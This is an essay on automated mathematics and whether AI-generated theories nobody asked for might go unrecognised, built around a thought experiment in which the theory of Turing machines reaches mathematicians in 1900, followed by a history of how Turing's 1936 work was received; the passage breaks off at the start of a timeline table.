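# Could AI develop valuable mathematics that people fail to recognise? The case of the Turing machine

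## Machines that prove theorems, and the separate question of which theorems matter

Automated mathematics is the use of computers to do mathematical work, from routine calculation to proving new theorems. A theorem is a statement that follows from agreed assumptions, called axioms, and a proof is the series of steps that shows this. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. During 2026, AI systems proved or refuted many conjectures, some more than a century old. People had given the systems these questions. If a system chose its own questions, its readers would also have to decide whether the answers were worth having.

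### Checking a proof, finding one, and forming a theory

An eighteenth-century puzzle illustrates the main tasks of mathematics. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walker could cross every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that nobody could. A walker who enters a piece of land in the middle of the route must also leave it, so every piece of land except the first and the last needs an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, one piece had five bridges and the other three had three each, so all four had an odd number, and a route allows at most two such pieces.

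Checking this proof means confirming each step, while finding it means starting from the puzzle and coming up with the argument. Forming a theory is different work, which involves choosing definitions and conjectures. Here it meant treating the map as points joined by lines and counting the lines that meet at each point, now called the point's degree. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) uses the case to explain what a good definition does. Someone who tries routes one at a time learns from each failure only that this route fails, whereas counting degrees settles Königsberg in seconds and also settles every other puzzle of the same type.

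Asvin G. also gives a rough history in which computers took over checking proofs in the twentieth century and are taking over finding them in the twenty-first, but could not create concepts when he wrote. Although his account of what AI cannot do predates the results of autumn 2026, the division of labour he describes is still useful.

Proving theorems and finding valuable concepts are overlapping tasks. For example, can dominoes cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard? Trying placements doesn't settle the question. But each domino covers one dark square and one light one, and the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists. The question didn't involve colour until the solver introduced it. A machine working on a hard problem may likewise have to form a new concept.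 People have a reason to value such a concept from the start because it answers a question they had asked, but they lack that reason when a concept answers no existing question.

A prover is a system that searches for a proof of a statement that someone supplies. An automated mathematician is a system that also chooses definitions and conjectures. It would produce a theory, meaning a set of definitions together with the theorems about them. Mathematicians tend to rank creating theories highest. In a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, repeats a similar saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures, and the greatest come up with definitions.

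### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, explains that a formal proof breaks each line of an argument into steps basic enough for a computer to verify. Lean, the proof assistant that matters most for recent AI work, is a programming language in which people and machines write such proofs. Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of definitions and machine-checked theorems, which new proofs can build on. Mathlib's contributors would like it to hold all of mathematics, though Sanderson says it is still very far from that. They also have views about what belongs in it, so a correct proof is not automatically included.

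Until recently, translating a proof into formal language was slow and needed an expert. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check came only in November 2026, when AI systems were already doing the translating. That September, Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. Two months later, Quanta Magazine reports, the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

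All this establishes that statements are true, but leaves open whether they are worth proving. Lean can confirm by calculation the theorem that 48,271 + 90,356 = 138,627. It can also confirm Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number, which has a short proof: the product of all the primes on any finite list, plus one, has a prime factor that is missing from the list. Lean's confirmation means the same thing in both cases. Yet nobody has any use for the sum, while mathematicians have taught Euclid's theorem for more than two thousand years.

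Novelty does not distinguish the two, since quite possibly no one had ever written down that particular sum, and a program could quickly print a million more like it. Difficulty does not distinguish them either. Finding the prime factors of a random 250-digit number takes an enormous amount of computing, but hardly anyone would want to know them.

### Provers in 2026, and the people who set their problems

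AI theorem provers improved very quickly over the year. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. It also mentioned that in May, AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems.

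Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the announcement was four pages long and the Lean proof was 17 million lines. Whether people can understand a proof of that size is a separate question.

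The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model that had solved Navier–Stokes. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures from the company's repository. The papers fall into 372 families of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

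*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke the collection down four days later. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples (single cases that refute a general claim). By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers.

For each of these results, somebody had written the problem down and wanted the answer before the model started. Mathematicians had at least roughly settled whether the problem was interesting by circulating it, and the model's task was to find the answer. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, thinks AI does best in this setting, where the questions already exist, mathematicians have already developed the relevant concepts, and there is a large literature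 of methods to draw on.

Even then, the value of an answer can be in doubt. Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, finds the Navier–Stokes solution technically impressive but thinks we learn little about real fluids from it, because the flows it constructs are unphysical and probably unstable. He would have preferred a proof that flows stay smooth forever except for some exceptional set of starting conditions. The research group Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it assembled a set of open problems for testing AI. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that results differ in significance and that the group relied on the opinions of mathematicians, chiefly its editorial board, to sort the problems into tiers.

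So people have a reason to look at the solution to a famous problem, though the solution may not be important. At first, they would not have even that reason to look at a theory nobody had asked for.

### Systems that go beyond the problems people set

Some systems from 2026 do part of the work of forming a theory. In May, Google DeepMind described a workbench on which mathematicians direct AI agents through open-ended research. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) lists "theory building" among the activities the workbench supports, along with literature search, computation and theorem proving. In early tests, it helped researchers solve open problems, find new directions to study and turn up references they had missed. But it is designed for a mathematician to take part throughout, so a person with an interest in the outcome is there when a new idea appears.

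*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes a system that uses no human mathematical knowledge. Its agent starts from a set of axioms for propositional logic, the elementary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", discovers theorems, and uses them to prove further theorems. This is the right kind of autonomy, but in a very small domain that is far from research mathematics. Other programs use a formula to score the concepts they invent.

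Mathematicians disagree about how capable AI will become at mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. He argues that present systems improve against objectives that people supply, and asks what the objective would be for discovering algebra or calculus.

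His challenge has some force, because no one has a good measure of success for this kind of work. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which reports a test of AI systems on solved but unpublished problems, says that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things, but concedes that the test's organisers have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system can do it. Sanderson doubts that a benchmark will ever capture this ability. A company can announce that its model has disproved a conjecture, he says, but announcing that the model has made a really good conjecture would make little impression. He expects the evidence to come from a change in how mathematicians talk about working with the models. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, adds that a benchmark and a training environment are much the same thing, so people cannot easily train a model to do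 what they cannot score.

That is a reason to expect slow progress on machines that reliably pick good definitions, but a weaker reason to think that machines will never produce a good one. A system can generate many theories without being able to tell which are good, and some of them may be good anyway.

### A library that grows with nobody looking

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson imagines a program whose only instruction is to extend Mathlib. It would work on a private copy to avoid filling the shared library with material its contributors would not want. It would make up its own conjectures, theories and definitions, and Lean would check every proof, so nobody would need to supervise it. Someone could supply the computing power and come back ten years later to see what it had produced. Sanderson expects much of the output to be useless, but he would be very surprised if it contained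 no interesting mathematics.

His model is the way programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, by playing against themselves without human supervision. The comparison holds for half of the problem, because Lean determines which steps of a proof are valid just as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. But a game of Go also ends with a winner, and the program learns from the result. For a prover working on a problem that someone has posed, solving it is the equivalent of winning. A program that merely extends a library has no such result to learn from.

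An AI could not try every possible proof either. Asvin G. calculates that a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step has 100<sup>10</sup> possible paths, a one followed by twenty zeros. Sanderson accepts that a random walk through logic would not work, and suggests that a second model supervise the first, using rules of thumb about what looks useful. The second model would then be a judge, meaning a person, group or model that decides which mathematics is worth keeping or developing. If its judgement were poor, it could stop a promising theory after the first few definitions, before any person had read it.

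Sanderson mentions a project of roughly this sort that the mathematician Terence Tao has discussed, an exhaustive search through possible systems of algebra. Most choices of axioms yield nothing of interest. Occasionally one is rich in theorems, and people can then look for a reason to care about it. The axioms for a group, one of the central structures of modern algebra, describe symmetry. A reader who did not know that would find them arbitrary and would have little reason to stop at them in the output of a search.

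Sanderson says that after ten years there will be something in the library, and then asks, "is it useful or not? How do you suss that out?" The only method he offers is the supervising model. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the ability to recognise which questions matter and which structures are meaningful as the core of mathematical research, and assumes that people have it. But people might lack this ability where it matters most, when a theory is so far from anything they know that they cannot yet see what it is for. An automated mathematician could then produce a deep new theory, and the people or models judging it might discard it as uninteresting.

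## The thought experiment: a machine delivers the theory of Turing machines too early

Several writers have imagined similar situations. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) described an AI that makes its own definitions, conjectures and theorems. He called the result "Alien math", far ahead of what people can understand or use, and at the time considered it distant science fiction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) compare such a system to an unmanned probe on a new planet and ask how it could identify what is worth reporting back.

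In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel asked how anyone would identify the next idea like the bit if AI systems wrote millions of papers. Patel said that engineers at Bell Labs in the 1940s were writing many papers about how to turn signals into digits and send them over analogue wires. One of those papers introduced the bit, the unit of information, which turned out to matter in many other fields.

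The engineers at Bell Labs could use the bit at once because they had signals to send. A theory that arrived before its readers had any use for it would be harder to recognise. The theory of Turing machines would have had this problem in 1900, 36 years before Alan Turing published it.

### The device and its rule table

A Turing machine is an abstract device that works on a tape, a row of squares endless in both directions. Each square holds one symbol from a fixed finite alphabet. One symbol, the blank, fills all but finitely many squares at the start. A head stands over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and it begins in a designated one.

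A rule table determines everything the machine does, with one entry for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry gives the symbol to write on the current square, the direction to move the head one square, and the next state or an instruction to halt. If Q is the set of states and Γ the alphabet, the table is a function from Q × Γ to Γ × {left, right} × (Q ∪ {halt}). The machine carries out the entry for its current state and the symbol under its head, and repeats this until it reaches an instruction to halt.

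Here is a table with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 0 (the blank) and 1.

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

Starting in state A on a blank tape, the machine uses only four squares, and the head begins on the third from the left.

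| Step | State | Symbol read | Action | The four squares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | write 1, right, B | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | write 1, left, A | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | write 1, left, B | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | write 1, left, A | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | write 1, right, B | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | write 1, right, halt | 1 1 1 1 |

The machine stops after six steps with four 1s on the tape. Changing only the last entry in the table, so that it sends the machine to state A instead of halting it, would make the machine move back and forth between the two middle squares forever.

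Each of the four entries allows two symbols, two directions and three continuations (A, B or halt), which gives 12<sup>4</sup> = 20,736 possible tables of this size. Started on a blank tape, each of these machines either halts within six steps or never halts. Larger tables are much harder to predict. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps.

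### One machine that can imitate all the others

A rule table is finite text, so it can be written on a tape. With R and L for right and left and H for halt, the example above becomes 1RB 1LB 1LA 1RH. By the universal machine theorem, a single Turing machine U can imitate any other from such a description. For every machine M and every input w, if U starts with the code of M followed by w, it halts exactly when M would halt on w, and it leaves the same result in coded form.

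The proof describes how U works. U keeps three things on its tape: the code of M, a note of M's current state, and a copy of M's tape with a mark on the square where M's head would be. U finds the mark, reads the symbol there, and searches the code for the entry that matches this symbol and M's current state. If the entry is an instruction to halt, U halts. Otherwise it writes the new symbol, shifts the mark one square and updates the note of the state. All of this is comparing and copying, which a fixed rule table can do. U can imitate machines with far more states than it has, because it stores the names of their states as strings of symbols on the tape.

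This theorem shows that one machine can do every task for which we might otherwise expect to need a new machine, if it is given different text for each. Quanta Magazine's *Alan Turing's Most Important Machine Was Never Built* (2023) traces modern computers to this idea, though historians disagree about how directly the idea led to them.

### Why no machine decides halting

Given the code of M and an input w, can a machine work out whether M will ever halt on w? Running U on them gives the answer only if M halts, because U then halts too. If M never halts, an observer waits forever without knowing whether the next step will be the last. A machine that decides halting would have to stop with the right answer for every M and w, and no such machine exists. The proof follows.

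1. Suppose that there is such a machine, H. Given the code of M and an input w, H always halts, with output 1 if M halts on w and output 0 if it does not.
2. Use H to build another machine, D. Given a string x, D makes a second copy of x and runs H on the pair (x, x). This tests whether the machine with code x halts when its input is its own code. If the output is 1, D enters an endless loop. If the output is 0, D halts.
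3. D has a finite rule table, so it has a code, d. Start D on the input d.
4. If D halts on d, then H outputs 1 for the pair (d, d), and so D loops forever. If D does not halt on d, then H outputs 0, and so D halts. Either way there is a contradiction.
5. The only assumption was that H exists. Therefore it does not.

Turing's proof was about a closely related question, whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. Later logicians gave the version about halting. Turing used his result to answer the Entscheidungsproblem, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide if any given logical formula is provable. For any machine M and input w, one can write a formula whose assumptions describe the starting tape and the rule table, and whose conclusion is that M eventually halts. The formula is provable exactly when M halts on w, so a machine that could decide provability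 could also decide halting, which is impossible.

This shows that no Turing machine solves Hilbert's problem. Concluding that no mechanical procedure solves it also requires accepting that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can do by following fixed rules. This claim is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who gave his own negative answer to Hilbert in 1936. It has no proof in the usual sense, because "whatever a person can do by following fixed rules" is an informal idea. Mathematicians accept the thesis, and Klainerman applies the result to present-day AI, arguing that however many proofs AI makes possible, there is still no procedure guaranteed to settle every problem.

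### A parcel for the mathematicians of 1900

Suppose that early in 1900 a machine sends a parcel to a group of leading mathematicians, who will judge its contents. It contains the definition of a Turing machine, the method of coding rule tables, the universal machine theorem and the halting theorem, with complete proofs. It has no introduction and no explanation of what the theory is for. The judges check the proofs and find them correct, then have to decide whether anyone should spend time on the theory.

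The definition of a Turing machine would seem arbitrary to the mathematicians who received it. It specifies one tape rather than two, and a head that moves only one square at a time. Other choices would make an equally good definition, and no explanation would come with these. To follow the universal machine in detail, the mathematicians would have to read several pages of rule tables, and at the end they would see no connection to their own problems in number theory, geometry or the theory of functions.

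The main theorem might even count against the theory. It proves that an invented device cannot perform a certain task, which sounds like a fault in the device, and readers would naturally try to design a better one. The theorem is deep because no better device exists. That claim is the Church–Turing thesis, which the machine's definitions and theorems would not include.

The proof would also look familiar. In 1891 Georg Cantor had shown that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list, he built a new sequence that differs from the first sequence in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The machine D works the same way, since it behaves differently from each machine on that machine's own code. A judge in 1900 could reasonably have described the halting theorem as just Cantor's argument applied to machines.

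Few mathematicians then worked on formal logic. Gottlob Frege had published a formal language for it in 1879, but pron, in *Finite of Sense and Infinite of Thought*, a history of computation and logic, reports that Frege's contemporaries ignored or rejected his ideas and that someone else had to spread them. Some of the judges might have thought of Charles Babbage, who spent decades designing a programmable calculating engine. But a device that moves along a tape one square at a time would have seemed a poor design for a practical calculator.

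The judges of 1900 could not have known that the parcel answered the Entscheidungsproblem, because Hilbert had not yet posed it. They also could not have foreseen the programmable computer or the science that grew up around it. That science is largely theoretical, but Quanta Magazine's *Does Computer Science Need Computers?* (2026) points out that people would never have asked many of its questions without computers. The blogger duskgoo, in *AI*, traces the theories of computability, complexity and information to results about what nobody can know or predict. Wolfram (2026), in *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, holds that great mathematics is defined by its questions more than by anything else, and the judges would not have had the questions that the parcel answered.

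Still, the judges might not have rejected the parcel outright. *-Cohesive Rings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assesses a new algebraic definition that a chatbot appears to have coined. The author knew of no equivalent definition, saw that there were non-trivial examples, and thought that classifying them could be very hard, so guessed that a strong classification result could go into a mid-tier journal. Turing machines would have passed the same tests in 1900. The definition would have been new, examples are easy to write down, and no algorithm can sort all the machines that halt from those that do not. Judges who used these tests might have badly underrated the theory but still published it, so that a later reader could find it.

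Researchers may soon be able to test part of this thought experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of English published before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later discoveries independently, and give Turing's 1936 paper as one example, though they report no result for it. A researcher could also show such a model Turing's definitions mixed with worthless ones and ask it which deserve study.

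A low rating from this model would be hard to interpret, because the model might fail to recognise the value of Turing machines because it lacks the ability, not because its knowledge stops in 1930. Given examples of Python code, it writes correct programs only if they are one line long or small changes to an example. A high rating would be doubtful too, because later ideas could have influenced it. The model knows some details of the Second World War, so its training text includes later material, and a modern language model graded its answers during training.

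### A known question, an explanation, or bare code

The judges' opinion of the parcel depends on when it arrives. In August 1900, only months after the imagined delivery, Hilbert presented his list of problems in Paris. In the tenth, he asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. A judge who knew this problem would have had a reason to care about procedures in general, but connecting it to the parcel would still have been very hard. Mathematicians did not prove until 1970 that no such procedure exists, and they needed the theory of computation to do it.

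Hilbert posed the Entscheidungsproblem in the 1920s. Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013) explains that the problem still seemed open even after Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. If the parcel arrives at this point, the judges can value the theory as a means to an answer they want, much as a puzzle-solver values the idea of colouring the chessboard. They would still have to notice the connection, unless the machine had included the theorem about provability. Turing wrote for readers in this position, and he put the Entscheidungsproblem in his paper's title.

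Alternatively, the parcel could arrive in 1900 with an explanation. Turing justified his definition by analysing how a person calculates, and the machine could do the same in a few pages. It could ask the judges to imagine a clerk who works on squared paper with a pencil and a list of instructions. The tape stands for the paper, the states for the clerk's states of mind, and the rule table for the instructions. The halting theorem then states a limit on what any clerk can work out by following rules. Observatories employed such clerks in 1900, so the judges would have understood the comparison, and some would probably have found the result striking.

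An explanation therefore makes it much harder to argue that the judges could not have seen the value. But a proof assistant cannot check whether the explanation is right, and a machine can attach a persuasive one to every theory it produces, including the worthless ones. In *Turing Conjugation*, Lacker imagines an AI that occasionally invents new mathematics and contacts human mathematicians to share it. He notes that human mathematicians already have to convince established colleagues that their work is good. The judges would probably read a single parcel with a good covering letter. If they received thousands, they would read few of them. Tao told Patel that AI-generated submissions are already flooding many journals.

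In a third version, the judges receive formal code without meaningful names such as "tape", "state" and "halt". The definition of a Turing machine becomes something like "an object of type T17 consists of two finite sets, a chosen element of each, and a function from pairs to triples". All the proofs remain valid. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. Changing the names throughout does not affect this. Formal logic also gives no reason for introducing any particular definition. It allows "a or b" as an abbreviation for "not both not-a and not-b", but gives no reason why that combination deserves a name when countless others do not.

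Reading such a parcel would be like reading the code of an unfamiliar program. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that findings about how people understand programs will also apply to proofs. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud as they worked on existing software. A programmer today can guess what a piece of unlabelled code does if it resembles familiar code, such as a routine for sorting a list. The judges of 1900 had never seen a program, so they would have had nothing to compare the parcel with.

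A program that extended Mathlib for ten years without supervision might well produce code with almost no explanation. Systems built on language models can write ordinary mathematical prose and explain what they are doing, so their output is more like a theory delivered with an explanation.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about automated mathematicians can now take the form of an argument.

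1. A machine can form theories that nobody asked for.
2. Some of these theories are valuable.
3. Judges cannot see the value from what they receive.
4. Nobody develops what the judges reject.
5. Nobody soon reaches the same theory by another road.

Therefore, people lose valuable mathematics.

The successes of provers in 2026 are only weak evidence for the first premise, because people had chosen the problems. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, describes most AI results as either counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove or new uses of known techniques on existing problems. Neither requires a new theory. Some systems do invent definitions, but on a smaller scale. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) presents a method that improved the discovery of concepts in elementary number theory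 and finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements.

In *All the math we will not see*, Della Corte (2026) gives a reason to doubt that machines will go much further by themselves. He imagines today's AI technology in Babylon in 600 BC, or in London in 1550, trained only on the mathematics of the time. He doubts that anyone would expect the Babylonian system to find Archimedes' results on floating bodies, or the London system to invent the abstract algebra of the twentieth century. In his view, new mathematics depends partly on practical needs and experience of the physical world, which AI systems almost entirely lack. By the same reasoning, a machine in 1900 would have been unlikely to produce the theory of Turing machines. The thought experiment can assume that it did, because it tests whether people would recognise the theory, but an argument about real machines cannot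 make that assumption.

If the second premise were false, we would lose nothing by throwing the theories away. The premise is easy to accept if value belongs to the mathematics itself, since a system that generates enough theories will probably produce a good one eventually. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues instead that theorems get their significance from the value people assign to them. On his view, it is less clear what it means for a theory to be valuable when nobody values it.

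The third premise could be true for two reasons. The judges might miss evidence of value that is in the parcel, in which case better judges would help. Or the evidence might not exist yet. Tao takes the second view in his conversation with Patel. He thinks it is hard to tell whether an idea will be fruitful because that depends on the future, including which ideas a culture happens to adopt. For example, early computers could have used three-valued digits instead of bits. If he is right, even an excellent judge in 1900 could not have graded the parcel correctly.

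Judging a new theory also takes time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson contrasts a proof that connects two known fields with one that builds what he calls a new mountain of theory. Experts can follow a connection quickly because they know both fields. A new theory takes much longer to learn, and the worst outcome is to spend years on it and then find an error. A proof assistant removes that risk, but the judges still have to learn the theory before they know whether it is valuable.

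Mathematicians also tend to reward theorems more than the definitions behind them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis writes that he regards two definitions as his best work, but that his standing rose permanently when he used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture in his field. Readers who paid little attention to the definition could recognise the value of the theorem because the conjecture was already famous, whereas the parcel of 1900 settles no famous conjecture.

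A machine could replace the human judges, but it would not necessarily do better. According to *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), a system might learn to predict accurately which definitions and theorems mathematicians will find interesting. If it learned from the mathematicians of 1900, it would probably reject Turing machines, as they would have. Turing himself argued in a 1947 lecture, quoted in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026), that a mathematical machine needs contact with people so that it can "adapt itself to their standards".

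The argument is missing a step between its third and fourth premises. Judges who see no value in a theory could still keep it and work on it just in case, so the argument works only if they reject what they do not understand. In practice they must reject nearly everything, because trivial theorems multiply quickly. Barkeshli and colleagues illustrate this by taking some number of true statements, joining every pair with "and", and then doing the same to the results. Ten statements become about a hundred, then ten thousand, and after five rounds there are about 10<sup>32</sup>.

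Someone may still develop a rejected theory later if it survives in an archive. The fourth premise rules this out. That premise is most plausible when the machine has its own judge, like the supervising model that Sanderson suggested. Under Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria, an autonomous discovery system picks a few of its proposals as discoveries, adds them to its knowledge and starts again from there. If such a system passed over the definition of a Turing machine, it would never reach the universal machine.

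The first four premises show only that nobody develops one copy of the theory. If somebody else soon finds it again and sees its value, the loss is only a delay. The fifth premise makes the loss lasting, and there are reasons to think it is sometimes true. Barkeshli and colleagues think that the history of mathematics probably resembles the history of life, in which many features depend on chance events. Della Corte worries that if mathematicians everywhere adopt the same AI tools, mathematics will become more uniform, leaving fewer ways to reach any given theory. A second machine might find the theory again, but that would not help if its judges had the same standards as the first machine's.

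The fifth premise is false in Turing's case, because Church answered Hilbert's question in the same year using a different definition of equivalent power. If the judges of 1900 had thrown the parcel away, mathematicians would have waited about 36 years for its contents.

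## How the work of Turing and Post was in fact received

Turing's real readers, unlike the imagined judges of 1900, already knew the question that his theory answered. By 1936 Hilbert had made the Entscheidungsproblem, the question of whether there is a mechanical test for provability, famous among logicians.

### Turing's argument for his definition

Logicians could have proved a positive answer to Hilbert's question by giving one working procedure, without defining "procedure" in general. To prove a negative answer, they had to rule out every procedure, including those nobody had thought of. Turing therefore needed a definition that plausibly left nothing out, and he found it by analysing how a person calculates with pencil and paper. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) starts from the limits of human memory and argues roughly as follows.

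1. The person writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. A long strip of squares would do as well as a page.
2. There are only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look so alike that the person could not tell them apart.
3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and can shift attention only a limited distance at a time.
4. The person has only finitely many relevant states of mind, because with infinitely many, some would again be too alike to distinguish.
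5. The symbols in view and the present state of mind together determine the next step.

A machine with a finite rule table can copy every step such a person takes. The machine reads one square at a time, but it can read several in turn and use its state to store what they contain.

Turing gave a mathematical reason for the second point in a footnote that Corry (2017) quotes in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*. He treated a symbol as a region of ink inside a square of side one, and measured the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Any infinite set of symbols then contains pairs that are as close together as one likes. He also offered a version for readers who disliked the talk of states of mind, in which the clerk stops after every step and replaces the state of mind with a note explaining how to go on. Even so, Turing described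 the claim that the machine's operations include all those a person uses to compute a number as his "contention", not a theorem.

### Logicians saw the value quickly

Church reached an answer to Hilbert's problem first. On 29 May 1936 Turing told his mother that he had just sent off his main paper, and that Church had just published on the same subject. The catalogue of Turing's letters at King's College, Cambridge (*AMT/K/1*) records that Turing and his teacher Max Newman thought Turing's method different enough to justify a second paper. That August Turing added an appendix outlining a proof that his definition of computability and Church's are equivalent.

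Although Turing's work came after his own, Church reviewed it favourably in 1937 and coined the name "Turing machine". *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* compares Turing's definition of computability with two equivalent ones, Church's own and one that grew out of Gödel's work. Church thought Turing's definition made the match with the ordinary idea of calculation "evident immediately", while the other two were easier to build into a system of symbolic logic.

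According to Big Questions Online, Gödel told Church that Church's approach was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", but he found Turing's "most satisfactory" and explained Turing's result in a 1939 lecture. Stillwell (2004), in *Emil Post and His Anticipation of Gödel and Turing*, adds that Gödel had not believed that computability could have a precise definition until he read Turing's paper. But Cassou-Noguès (2008), in *Gödel and Turing's thesis*, uses unpublished notes to show that after 1964 Gödel criticised Turing for equating finite procedures with mechanical ones, and argued that some finite procedures might not be mechanical. Most logicians had accepted Turing's definition long before then. In 1948 Turing wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, that logicians agreed his definition was the correct account of "purely mechanical".

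Church and Gödel were unusually well prepared to judge Turing's theory, because each had tried to define computation himself and could see what Turing's definition did better. They praised the definition and the answer to Hilbert, but even they paid less attention to the universal machine, which later became famous. Church's review does not discuss it. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis was one of the first to suggest the universal machine as a model of what real computers can calculate, but he told readers of his textbook that they could skip that page.

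### A thin response at Princeton

Turing arrived in Princeton in September 1936 to work near Church. The mathematics department had many famous members, but he wrote home that many of the logicians, including Gödel, had left. Church arranged for him to speak to the Mathematics Club on 2 December, and few people came. "One should have a reputation if one hopes to be listened to," Turing wrote in a letter that Corry quotes.

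After the paper was published, only two people asked for offprints. Hermann Weyl, who had belonged to Hilbert's inner circle and taken a leading part in the 1920s debates about the foundations of mathematics, did not comment on it. By February 1937 Turing was asking how to address an envelope to Bertrand Russell, and telling his mother he was disappointed by the paper's reception in Princeton. The response elsewhere was a little better. Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher at Cambridge, asked for a copy, and in October Heinrich Scholz, a logician in Münster, sent Turing a German translation.

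John von Neumann's silence is the best-known example of neglect. On 1 June 1937 he wrote a reference for Turing's Princeton fellowship application. Hodges, in *What von Neumann knew of Turing in 1937-39*, points out that he did not mention the paper on computable numbers, which had appeared about six months earlier. Von Neumann praised Turing's work on almost periodic functions and continuous groups, which he described as branches of mathematics that interested him. He offered Turing a job the following year, and The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Beyond the Turing machine* also attributes this to the work on groups.

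Von Neumann may not have read Turing's paper by June 1937, so the letter should not be read as a verdict on Turing machines. Many years later, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam thought, but was not certain, that von Neumann knew of the paper by 1939. Von Neumann had worked with Hilbert on the foundations of mathematics in the 1920s, but he left the field when he learned of Gödel's results in 1930. He had the ability and training to see the value of the theory, but he was paying attention to other things.

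Some readers may also have had good reason to be cautious. Wolfram (2016), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, recalls that mathematicians had proposed general accounts of computation before, and that one of these, the primitive recursive functions, had turned out not to cover every computation. A reader in 1936 could reasonably have expected Turing's and Post's accounts to fall short in the same way.

On 14 October 1936, before his paper was in print, Turing told his mother that his current work had a possible application to ciphers. He thought he could sell some ciphers to the British government for a substantial sum, but had moral doubts about doing so.

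### From the universal machine to built computers

The universal machine keeps the code of the machine it imitates on the same tape as its data. A stored-program computer likewise holds its instructions in memory, so people can give it a new task without rewiring it. The main dates come from Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, which argues for Turing's influence, and from Corry, who doubts it.

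| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1936 | Turing describes the universal machine |
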